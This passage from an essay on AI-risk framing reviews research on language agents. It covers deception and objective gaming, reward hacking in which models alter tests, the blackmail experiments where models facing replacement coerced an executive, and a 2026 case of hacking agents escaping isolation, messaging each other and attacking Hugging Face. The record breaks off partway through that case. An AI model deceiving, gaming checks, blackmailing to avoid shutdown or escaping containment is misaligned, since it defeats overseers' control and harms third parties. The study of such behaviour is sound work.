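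Russell could hold both views because his worry, which was about machines that competently pursue an objective their designers got wrong, had never depended on language models. If a language model can't pursue anything competently, it isn't such a machine, and its failures are little evidence about machines that somebody may build in another way. Russell later signed the 2023 pause letter.

People who think language models are a dead end can take comfort in having more time, because dangerous systems would require some other invention. Safety researchers who thought companies might reach advanced AI through language models didn't have this comfort, and in 2021 some of them began writing about the dangers of the models themselves.

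### A list of harms from DeepMind

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) adopted much of the ethics agenda in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which drew on the parrots paper and the Stanford report for a list of 21 risks. All 23 authors gave DeepMind as an affiliation. A year earlier Google, which has the same parent company as DeepMind, had told its employees to take their names off the parrots paper.

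The list covers discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, chatbots that people mistake for something human, and damage to the environment and to jobs. Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as observed or anticipated. They also traced risks to their origins to help in choosing a remedy. For example, a model may reveal someone's private details because they were in its training text. Developers can remove such details from the text, use a training method that limits what the model retains about any one person, or restrict who may use the model.

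Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depend on superintelligence or on abilities several years away. For some of these, they referred readers to a shorter DeepMind paper from March 2021, the same month Bender and her co-authors presented "Stochastic Parrots". Four of the shorter paper's six authors also worked on the Weidinger paper.

### Deception without intent

The shorter paper, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), used "language agent" for any machine learning system that can act only by producing text. GPT-3 fits this definition, although it would have counted as a tool in the older dispute over tools and agents. Safety researchers had mostly thought about systems that act in the physical world, such as cleaning robots. Kenton and colleagues disagreed with an influential 2016 review which had held that systems that only speak or recommend could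 do relatively little harm.

The researchers were concerned with accidents in which designers build a system they didn't intend. This can happen because the training data is wrong for the purpose, the training process rewards the wrong thing, or the system encounters situations its designers never considered. They listed four kinds of bad behaviour that could result: deception, manipulation, harmful content and gaming an objective.

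Their definition of deception comes from research on animal signals. A system deceives a person if three things are true:

- The person registers something, Y, from the system. Y may be the system's silence.
- The person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
- X is false.

"Benefit" can simply mean a lower loss or a higher reward. For example, a chatbot trained on users' ratings might write "I have checked these figures" without having checked anything. If users believe it and give it top marks, this is deception. If it gets the date of a battle wrong and its ratings don't change, it has only made an error. Kenton and colleagues thought the distinction useful because designers can't prevent every error but may be able to stop rewarding deceit.

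The definition avoids the dispute about communicative intent because it doesn't require anyone to show that the chatbot means anything by its words. But it hardly applies to a model trained only to predict stored text, because the model's loss depends on how well it predicts that text, not on how readers react. GPT-3 could mislead people, but its training did not reward it for doing so. Training on human ratings changes this by making the reward depend on people's reactions.

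Kenton and colleagues already had examples of language systems gaming their objectives. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to summarise texts and rewarded it using a second model that had learned to imitate human judgements. Eventually the second model scored the summaries highly even though people rated them poorly. In another, two programs learned to negotiate by practising against each other. They learned to deceive without being designed to. Because their reward depended only on the deal, they also drifted into a language that people couldn't understand.

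Restricting a system to text should make it easier to control, but Kenton and colleagues did not consider this restriction foolproof. A sufficiently intelligent system might persuade the person guarding it to give it internet access.

The safety researchers described the parrots paper as a study of dangers from the size of models and data sets, and called their own work complementary. They did not dispute the parrot description, but it did not reassure them. The later list of 21 risks was less helpful because it cited their paper as a source on long-term risks, although they had said they were also writing about current systems. A policymaker who read only the list would have learned very little about systems that pursue the wrong objective.

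### A neutral name

"Foundation model" was easier for safety researchers to adopt than "stochastic parrot" because it doesn't imply anything about whether models understand language. In April 2023, the British government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce to work on the safe use of such models, and by November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. Researchers also began to write about "foundation model agents", such as AutoGPT, which give a foundation model memory, tools and a way of planning. The term keeps the Stanford picture of an unfinished base that people build on, but here they build an agent.

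Some safety researchers preferred this kind of agent because it takes its goal in ordinary words and writes out its reasoning, so a person or another program can read its plan before the scaffold carries it out. An agent that has learned entirely by trial and error doesn't produce a readable plan. This advantage may not last, because further training that rewards only results could make the written reasoning a poor guide to what the agent is doing.

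### Four marks of agency

In June 2023 a group of mostly AI safety and machine learning researchers presented a paper on agents at FAccT, the conference where the parrots paper had appeared two years earlier. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) addressed ethics scholars directly and in their own vocabulary. David Krueger, one of the lead authors, later sat on Bernie Sanders's panel.

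Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and list four characteristics of it. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system can write the review given only the topic.

| Mark | A system has more of it if it... | In the literature review |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | reaches a goal without being told how | The system chooses the searches and the papers |
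| Directness of impact | affects the world with no person in between | Nobody checks the steps along the way |
| Goal-directedness | acts as if built to achieve a measurable objective | The system works towards a finished review |
| Long-term planning | makes decisions that depend on one another over time | What it reads first affects what it looks for next |

None of the four marks requires understanding, so a stochastic parrot could have them all if somebody connected it to the right software. Chan and colleagues expressly set consciousness aside, and pointed out that people were already using models trained only on next-token prediction for multi-step tasks. They cited the parrots paper as a warning against exaggerating what models can do, but added that understating it is also a mistake because people then fail to prepare for the harm.

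The marks are less useful for deciding how agentic a particular system is, because there is no rule for combining them. A factory robot may work alone for weeks, yet Chan and colleagues say it has no agency because it affects only the product it is making. They also suggest that governments might forbid systems above some threshold of agency in areas such as finance, energy and criminal justice. Regulators would first need a way to measure agency, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that one still has to be developed.

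Most of Chan and colleagues' readers were likely to object instead that AI agency is a myth. Ethics scholars had argued that this myth hides the people who build AI systems and the often exploited workers who label their data. Chan and colleagues strongly agreed that these people are hidden, but wrote that AI agency, in their sense of the word, is "not a myth". They argued that people who rule it out in advance won't notice when they are handing their own agency to a machine.

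They compared AI systems to employees to separate agency from blame. An employee chooses how to do a job and may do it badly, but a court can still hold the employer liable for negligent hiring. The comparison is arguably even stronger for software, because a court can punish an employee but, with a program, can punish only the people behind it. It also gives ethics scholars a practical reason to discuss agency. If researchers had already described how such agents go wrong, a developer who released one could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

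Chan and colleagues used the same argument to challenge the assumption, made in some accountability research, that designers control what their systems do. This assumption implies that every harm is either a choice or a bug. But a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game left the course and drove in circles forever because this earned more points than finishing the race. Its designers were responsible for the reward but had not chosen this behaviour.

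The harms they expected would have been familiar to people at the conference. Rent-setting software may already have raised housing costs across the United States through many decisions that each looked unimportant. Recommender systems trained to keep people engaged over long periods have an incentive to change what those people want. As organisations delegate more decisions to software, people in general could lose power, or power could become concentrated in a small "coding elite".

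Chan and colleagues were careful with their evidence on power-seeking. One study had found that language models given more reinforcement learning were more likely to produce text expressing a desire for wealth or a desire not to be shut off. They noted that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it, a point that Bender or Shanahan might also have made.

Critics could also object that predicting increasingly agentic systems makes them seem inevitable. Chan and colleagues answered that a person can campaign to ban a technology while working to reduce the harm it will do if the campaign fails.

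### The parrot as an opponent

Other people who feared advanced AI mentioned the stochastic parrot view mainly to argue against it. In an October 2023 interview with the American television programme *60 Minutes*, Geoffrey Hinton accepted that language models predict the next word, but argued that a system has to understand a sentence to predict its next word really well. He had given GPT-4 a puzzle about a house whose rooms are white, blue or yellow, where yellow paint fades to white within a year and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that the blue rooms needed repainting and the yellow ones could be left to fade.

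One puzzle is weak evidence, since the training text may have included something similar. The later experiments with invented languages are much better evidence. Hinton's general point is sound if "understand" means having the competence that the prediction requires. It undermines the belief that a system trained to predict must remain too stupid to be dangerous. It doesn't show that a model has goals, and it doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who mean something else by "understand".

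Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman replied to the parrot description by tweeting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", according to the wiki article *Stochastic parrot*. The joke lowers people to the model's level and gives no reason to think that either is competent.

In March 2026, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, responded to a "stochastic parrot faction" that points to hallucinations, the false statements that models make with complete confidence. The faction argues that no normal mind would do this, so the model must be blindly matching patterns. Alexander prefers to call hallucinations "shameless guesses", since most people have made up an answer in an exam. An index to his blog, Astral Codex Ten, reproduces the passage under the heading *Stochastic parrot*.

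The loss formula helps explain why a model would guess. Suppose a training text says which month somebody was born in, and the model has no information about which month it was. If it gives each month a probability of 1/12, its loss is −log(1/12), or about 2.5. If it puts 99% of the probability on a phrase like "an unknown month" and divides the rest equally among the months, its loss is about 7.1. Training therefore favours spreading the probability over the months. When software then draws one at random, the reader sees a confident statement that the person was born in May, for example.

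Alexander is right that hallucinations don't prove the absence of a mind, but they don't prove its presence either, because a program that only matched patterns would face the same pressure to guess. His comparison also leaves out a difference that matters for safety. A student usually knows which answers were guesses and will often admit it if asked, whereas a model's text may not show how uncertain the model was. In the birthday example, the model's probabilities accurately reflected its uncertainty, and the false confidence appeared only when the software turned them into a sentence.

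### Prediction without agency

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, wants to build a system called Scientist AI that gives people honest probabilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Their design restricts the system's means to act and tries to remove its goals, but lets its intelligence grow.

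*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states the principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without having a preference about how the world turns out. Bengio wants to make people safe with a system that understands a great deal, whereas readers took comfort from the description of language models as parrots because it implied that the system understood nothing.

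An ordinary language model isn't good enough for this purpose. Bengio and his co-authors agree that a model trained only on human text is not goal-directed, but it may imitate people with harmful goals. Developers then add goals through further training or software built around the model.

Scientist AI would learn from text differently, because software would first turn most of the training text into records of who claimed what, and when. If somebody has written that AI will never surpass humans, the system learns only that this person wrote it. The claim being true is one possible explanation for why they wrote it, and their hopes or interests are others. Users could then ask how likely the claim is to be true, rather than what somebody would probably say about it.

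To answer, the system would consider many theories of how the world works and average their predictions. In symbols, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(T | data) × P(y | x, T)

where the sum is over theories T. A theory counts for more if it made the observed data likely, and for exponentially less as its description gets longer.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. In the example, two theories explain the past behaviour of the company's servers equally well. Under one, the patch has a 1% chance of destroying customer records, and under the other, a 30% chance, so the average is 15.5%. A system that had settled on the first theory would report 1%. If the company accepts no more than a 5% risk, ordinary software compares the 15.5% average with that limit and blocks the patch.

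A system that only answers questions can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. If developers rewarded it for accuracy over many years, it might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict. It might also choose among several forecasts that would each come true if people believed them. Bengio's group therefore wants developers to train the system only on a fixed dataset, and never to reward or select a version of it because of what happened after it answered. Under this training, in Kenton and colleagues' terms, no false answer could benefit the system.

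An early version of the proposal also had the system make forecasts for an imaginary world in which it did not exist. Critics objected that these forecasts would be less accurate, since people would use them in a world where the system did exist. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lets the system predict the effects of its own answers, provided that those effects play no part in its training. When each of several forecasts would come true if the system gave it, explicit rules that people can inspect determine which one it gives.

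The 2026 paper also contains a mathematical argument for safety. Training could produce an enormous number of different predictors, and a few of them would be dangerous. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If the possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the highest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

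The formula is useful only if both numbers are small, and the argument that they are is less rigorous. To cause a catastrophe, a predictor would have to understate the danger consistently across many questions. Bengio and his co-authors think this would very rarely happen by chance and that nothing in training would favour it. This is plausible, but people who worry about hidden goals fear that training may favour them for reasons nobody has noticed. The paper gives requirements for the software that labels claims, but no finished method for meeting them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and *AI Safety* also recommends independent checks on the whole system.

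### "The world wants agents"

The main practical objection is that companies and their customers want AI that does things. Bengio discussed this with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026. He first answered that a predictor can make other companies' agents safer by estimating the harm from each action before the agents take it. Unlike a monitor built from an ordinary language model, the predictor should have no reason to deceive anyone.

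His other answer is to build an agent from the predictor. Software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then carry out a suitable one. In 2012, Karnofsky drew the line between tools and agents at this last step. In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors had warned that their system could go wrong in a similar way if a user repeatedly asked it what an agent would do and then carried out the answers.

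The new plan differs because its safety goal is explicit and the predictor checks every action. Bengio told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for such an agent. But the proof published that summer covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to other work. If the agent's safety depends on the predictor's estimates, unintended errors also matter more, because software acts on the estimates without a person checking them first.

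Critics also worry that the system may come too late. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop it, had raised about $35 million, while training a model to compete with the best would cost billions. Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying justifies trying several approaches. He doesn't claim that this one would stop someone who wanted a dangerous agent, since they could remove the guardrail.

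## Did the descriptions make people take the risk less seriously?

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that the parrot image may now be harmful. They think it suited early language models but not those that reason in writing before they answer. A parrot's speech is unlike a person's and much less useful, and someone who knows little about language models may assume the same of what the models write. Such a person could underestimate the models, become more vulnerable to the risks of using them, and see less need to regulate them.

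Kempt and Lavie suggest that the stochastic parrot image may have reduced concern about agentic risk, but they offer no data. For that to have happened, people must have come across the image, concluded from it that AI systems can't pursue goals, and worried less as a result. Zimmerman and colleagues call the stochastic parrot "a popular mental model for Gen AI", which shows only that people have come across it. The image could also increase the demand for regulation. If a program understands nothing, that is a good reason to keep it out of courts and hospitals, and Gary Marcus and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" both called for more restraint.

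### Language researchers in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked language-processing researchers about catastrophe in the same survey in which about half thought a text-only model could understand language. They ran the survey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They analysed answers from 327 people who had recently co-written at least two papers in the field, about 5% of those who qualified.

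Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", and 67% agreed when the model could also learn from images or other data. On risk, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

If doubts about understanding made researchers complacent, the doubters should have been less likely to find a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, and the correlation between these two questions is not among them. The weakest one listed is 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so any link between the two answers was modest at most.

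Some of the results suggest the opposite. Only 37% of women thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58% of men, but women were more likely than respondents overall to find a catastrophe plausible (46%). Michael and colleagues also found sets of opinions that tended to go together. One of the sets, which they called "deep learning pessimism", combined a low opinion of much current research with the belief that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

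Neither result shows that doubt causes worry, since women and men in the field may differ in many other ways. The question about catastrophe also didn't distinguish a system pursuing its own goal from one that malfunctions. Some respondents disliked its wording because they traced every "decision" by an AI system back to decisions by people, a familiar argument in AI ethics.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

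In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about goals more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field found that their opinions formed two clusters, labeled "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

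| Statement | Agreed | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | Tool |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | Tool |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Tool |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | Agent |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Agent |

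People who expected AI to remain a tool were more likely to think the risks overstated. We would expect this if the idea of a tool reassured them, but the statement was about future AI of any kind, and none of the survey's statements mentioned parrots or foundation models. Also, if 37% expected tools without goals and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, at least 14% must have thought both.

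Field also found that the least worried participants knew the least about AI safety. One measure was familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew the term, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it, and people who work on AI safety probably chose the job because they were already worried.

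One part of the survey tested whether reading a text changed people's opinions. Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

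The written comments show at least that some experts infer from the nature of language models that they aren't dangerous. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant wrote that language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

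Other surveys have asked researchers about either the nature of AI or its dangers. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, found that only 29% of 303 researchers from several fields considered current language-processing systems intelligent. In a large 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The two surveys questioned different groups, so we can't tell from these figures whether those who denied that AI was intelligent also gave the lower probabilities.

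Results like these also depend heavily on who chooses to answer. The audience at the public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the event began.

### What happens when experimenters change the words

Bender and her critics both assume that the way people describe AI changes what others believe about it. In the interview *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) discuss how careless metaphors can hide harms and let people avoid responsibility. Kempt and Lavie make a similar complaint about Bender's own metaphor. Experiments only partly support the assumption behind both complaints.

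Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the parrot description, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and covered what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

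The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not lower it, perhaps because it was already low. People outside the companion group gave an average rating of only 1.62 to a set of capacities that included having intentions and free will. If most people already doubt that a language model has intentions, calling it a parrot may not change how they see it.

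The machine video made people feel more positive about language models, with an average rating of 4.98 out of seven, against 4.48 for those who saw no video. This is some evidence that a mechanical description can reassure people, although the question was about their general feelings, not about danger. In a second experiment, with 604 people, the same video made participants less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. A mechanical description may therefore make people like a system more and check it more carefully.

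Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, measured beliefs about losing control of AI. Four groups read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Two of these groups read a version with human-like wording, for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other two read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. A fifth group read articles that openly warned of catastrophe. The study had 815 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test.

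They compared results using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The evidence for both technologies together favoured the hypothesis that the wording did not affect worries about losing control, but the evidence for language models alone was inconclusive. Bender had earlier co-written a similar study of trust, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), in which 954 people were no more likely overall to trust products with human-like descriptions.

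The open warnings had a much clearer effect on some opinions. Readers became less positive about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and less confident in safety testing. But these articles, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons, produced no conclusive change in beliefs about losing control. Only 97 people read them, and they answered different questions about control before and after reading. Since even direct warnings didn't clearly change the answers on control, the lack of a change when only the verbs differed is weak evidence that wording has no effect.

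In the experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) distinguished acting independently from having feelings. They told people about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on and abandon its calculations to read about the wind. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came in.

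Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI in general as more harmful in all three experiments that tested this. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and much smaller in the last and largest, which had 1,451 participants. Describing Corion as sentient had this effect in only one of three experiments. This suggests that a description is more likely to reduce concern if people take it to mean that a system can't act independently than that it can't feel. But every participant read either that Corion was autonomous or that it wasn't. Without a neutral version, the experiments can't show whether denying autonomy reassures people or asserting it alarms them.

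The same experiments show why a correlation doesn't reliably predict what would happen if people's beliefs changed. Participants who thought AI more harmful were more likely to support bans on advanced AI, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) likewise found that people who perceived more risk were more supportive of slowing AI down. Yet when Pauketat and colleagues increased the perceived harm by describing Corion as autonomous, support for bans did not change. Even if the parrot image makes people less worried, it may not reduce their support for regulation in the way Kempt and Lavie fear.

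### Did the left look away?

In February 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that describing language models as mere next-word predictors had changed political behaviour. Kagan-Kans wrote that much of the intellectual left accepts this description and therefore treats questions about what AI can do as settled. Kagan-Kans considers Bender the person probably most responsible for this view, and argues that people who repeat her philosophical position about meaning at third hand mistake it for a finding about what the models can do.

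The evidence is mainly quotations. Kagan-Kans found versions of the view in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, in Cory Doctorow's lecture, and in a social media post with more than 70,000 likes. In autumn 2025, *n+1* predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that progress, already slowing, would stall. This is the most telling example, because somebody who believes it has little reason to prepare for more powerful systems.

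These quotations show that the view is common in left-wing magazines, but not that it made readers disengage. Kagan-Kans does not compare the quoted writers with left-wing writers who reject the view, and gives several other reasons for the left's scepticism. One is that the technology industry had spent years promoting cryptocurrencies. Another is that its executives build AI while warning that it might destroy the world, which makes the warning hard to believe. A third is that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have tended to leave universities for companies, so people who listen mainly to academics hear mostly from sceptics. Any of these could lead someone both to call AI "autocomplete" and to ignore it, even if the word itself had no influence.

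The dismissive description may also result from hostility to AI. A historian who commented on the essay wrote that humanities scholars mainly worry about what chatbots have done to education. The historian had often heard colleagues say that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, but thought they said this to cope with the problem.

Gita Jackson replied to Kagan-Kans in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson defended the view that language models just predict the next word, arguing that doing a simple calculation billions of times doesn't turn it into something else. But Jackson opposes AI mainly for other reasons, including what companies such as Uber did to workers, the decline of paid writing, and who profits. So Jackson holds the view that Kagan-Kans complains about but isn't indifferent to AI.

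*Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* denied that the left had disengaged and described Transformer as a newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, agreed with Kagan-Kans that the left risked losing the political argument and thought progressives needed to "get our story straight".

Kagan-Kans's essay also covers much more than agentic risk, including jobs, public services and the use of AI in election campaigns. A person could neglect all of these and still fear that machines will escape control. The essay acknowledges exceptions among politicians. Bernie Sanders was already warning about AI, and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, said that constituents came to him worried about what AI could do.

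### A worried public

Surveys support Bores's impression and show that the descriptions did not prevent widespread concern. In a nationally representative 2021 survey cited by Pauketat and colleagues, 69% of American adults thought AI might harm people in the United States, and 65% thought it might harm future generations. This concern had grown by 2023, when 48% agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction.

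The descriptions might still have made people take the risk less seriously. Without them, perhaps 60% would have expected extinction, and the survey can't rule this out. ChatGPT also came out between 2021 and 2023, and its release could easily have affected opinion more than a metaphor did. The question about extinction also doesn't distinguish people who fear AI with its own goals from people who fear what governments or criminals will do with AI.

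The parrot image also doesn't seem to dominate public thinking about AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people choose for AI, found that perceptions of AI as human-like and warm had increased rapidly. People who see AI as warm also tend to trust it, so somebody who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may be as unconcerned about the risk as somebody who dismisses it as a parrot.

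### A study that could show cause

To find out whether the parrot image reduces concern, researchers would need to assign descriptions at random. They could give everyone the same facts about what a system can do, then add the parrot image for one group, the term "foundation model" for another and no label for a third. Without the third group, they couldn't tell whether one description lowers concern or the other raises it. Participants would then answer separate questions about whether the system understands language, whether it could pursue a goal, and how much they worry about misuse, bias and losing control of it.

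The study could also test whether the parrot image reduces worry by leading people to infer that a system without understanding has no goals. Half of those who read about the parrot would also read that a system can pursue a goal without understanding anything, as a chess engine does. If the image reduced worry only among people who had not read this, the inference would probably be responsible.

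Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual level of significance, researchers need roughly

n ≈ 16 / d²

people in each group, where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The effect of autonomy on perceived harm in Pauketat and colleagues' first experiment was 0.28, which requires about 200 people per group. An effect of 0.1 requires 1,600. Hou and colleagues had between 162 and 191 people in each of their main groups, so they could easily have missed an effect that would matter across a whole country.

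Reading a description in one session is also very different from hearing it for five years. Researchers could expose people to the description repeatedly and question them again months later, ideally also recording something they do, such as signing a petition. Even this would show only how the description can affect people now, many of whom already know it. To find out how it affected people after 2021, researchers would need repeated surveys of the same people, starting before they first heard it, or a case where chance exposed some people and not others, such as a university course that taught the parrots paper in some years and dropped it in others.

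## Do the descriptions still fit models that act on their own?

Both descriptions date from a time when a language model completed a piece of text and stopped. By 2026 companies were running these models as agents that could work on a job for days, and some of these agents had broken into the computers of organisations unrelated to the job. Developers had changed how they train the models and the software they put around them. Only some of these changes contradict anything in either description.

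### From finishing sentences to finishing jobs

After the first phase of training, developers train models on instructions and human ratings. People write sample answers, then rank the model's answers, and a second program learns to predict the rankings. The developers adjust the model until this program scores its answers highly. This weakens the parrot description slightly, because readers' reactions now help determine the text. It fits the foundation description, since the Stanford group expected people to adapt an unfinished base. But the company that trained the base now usually does most of the adapting, and its customers receive something close to a finished assistant.

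Training that rewards results was a bigger change. In mathematics and programming, as Kempt and Lavie explain, software can check whether a model's answer is right and reward it accordingly. Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair a faulty program, and each attempt earns 1 if the program then passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. A common method compares each attempt's reward r with the average reward of the group:

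A = r − average r

If two attempts pass, the average is 0.5, so A is +0.5 for those two and −0.5 for the others. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. If one of them repaired the program and the other altered the tests, both still get +0.5, and unless somebody notices, training encourages the cheating as much as the repair.

The model now learns from text it wrote itself, and a sequence of words becomes more likely because it worked. This is hard to reconcile with the parrots paper's picture of a system stitching together word forms it has observed. The Stanford picture, in which people supply the purpose after training, also fits less well. A model that has practised on many checked tasks may already have acquired, before any customer gives it a job, a general tendency to get whatever result the checker rewards.

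In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, on his site Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio argues that "parrot" still fits, because this training only manipulates the data that the model goes on to parrot and the mechanism is still next-token prediction. He is right about the mechanism. But this training also makes a model better at achieving things by talking, and people found the word "parrot" reassuring because a parrot doesn't improve in that way.

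Models also now write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known model to do this by default. Kempt and Lavie cite a proof that working step by step lets such networks solve a strictly larger class of problems than they can in a single step. They count this "simulated reasoning" as real reasoning, but consider it brittle because the models lack common sense and contact with the world. The change doesn't affect the definition of a foundation model. It also doesn't affect Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, since the steps are only more text.

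Adding tools and scaffolds to a model doesn't contradict either description, because both describe the model, not the software around it. Margaret Mitchell made this point about the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026. But many people had found it reassuring that a model's text went to a reader who could ignore it, and no reader has that chance when a scaffold acts on the text.

Finally, developers run many agents at once. Salvaggio points out that "1,200 agents" usually means one model run 1,200 times. He argues that this either gives a developer many chances to catch a mistake or repeats the same mistake many times.

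### The blackmail experiments

The story of the executive's affair, which Bender dismissed as interactive fiction, comes from the best-known experiments on whether such agents would act against the people they work for. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave each of 16 models from several companies a harmless business goal and control of an email account at an invented firm. They varied whether the firm was about to replace the model and whether the firm's new strategy conflicted with the model's goal.

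No model blackmailed anyone when neither was the case. When both were, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80. Explicitly telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. The emails put the executive's secret close to the news of the shutdown, and the researchers had deliberately removed the gentler ways for the model to protect its goal, so it was obvious what the model was expected to do. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged all this, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

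*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, made a broader criticism. It compared studies of scheming AI to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into them. It called for proper control conditions and more careful use of words like "wants".

Every version of the blackmail study, including the control, contained the secret, so the models were responding to the conflict and not just to the secret. But this doesn't rule out role-play, because blackmail is more likely in a story about a threatened machine than in one about a contented machine.

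Another result counts against the objection. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. One would expect the opposite if it were merely playing along with an obvious fiction. However, the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written rather than assigning these beliefs at random, and the model may have been less likely to express doubts about the situation in runs that were already heading for blackmail.

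Experiments like this can't show what agents do when nobody has written a plot for them. In 2026 there were real cases to examine.

### Seven hundred agents

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to obtain a hidden piece of text by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be done in the specified way. By 11 July about 700 of the agents were attacking the AI platform Hugging Face.

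The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than a million entries from a message board the agents had made for themselves.

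OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of those with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages in shared internal software, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of these agents ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

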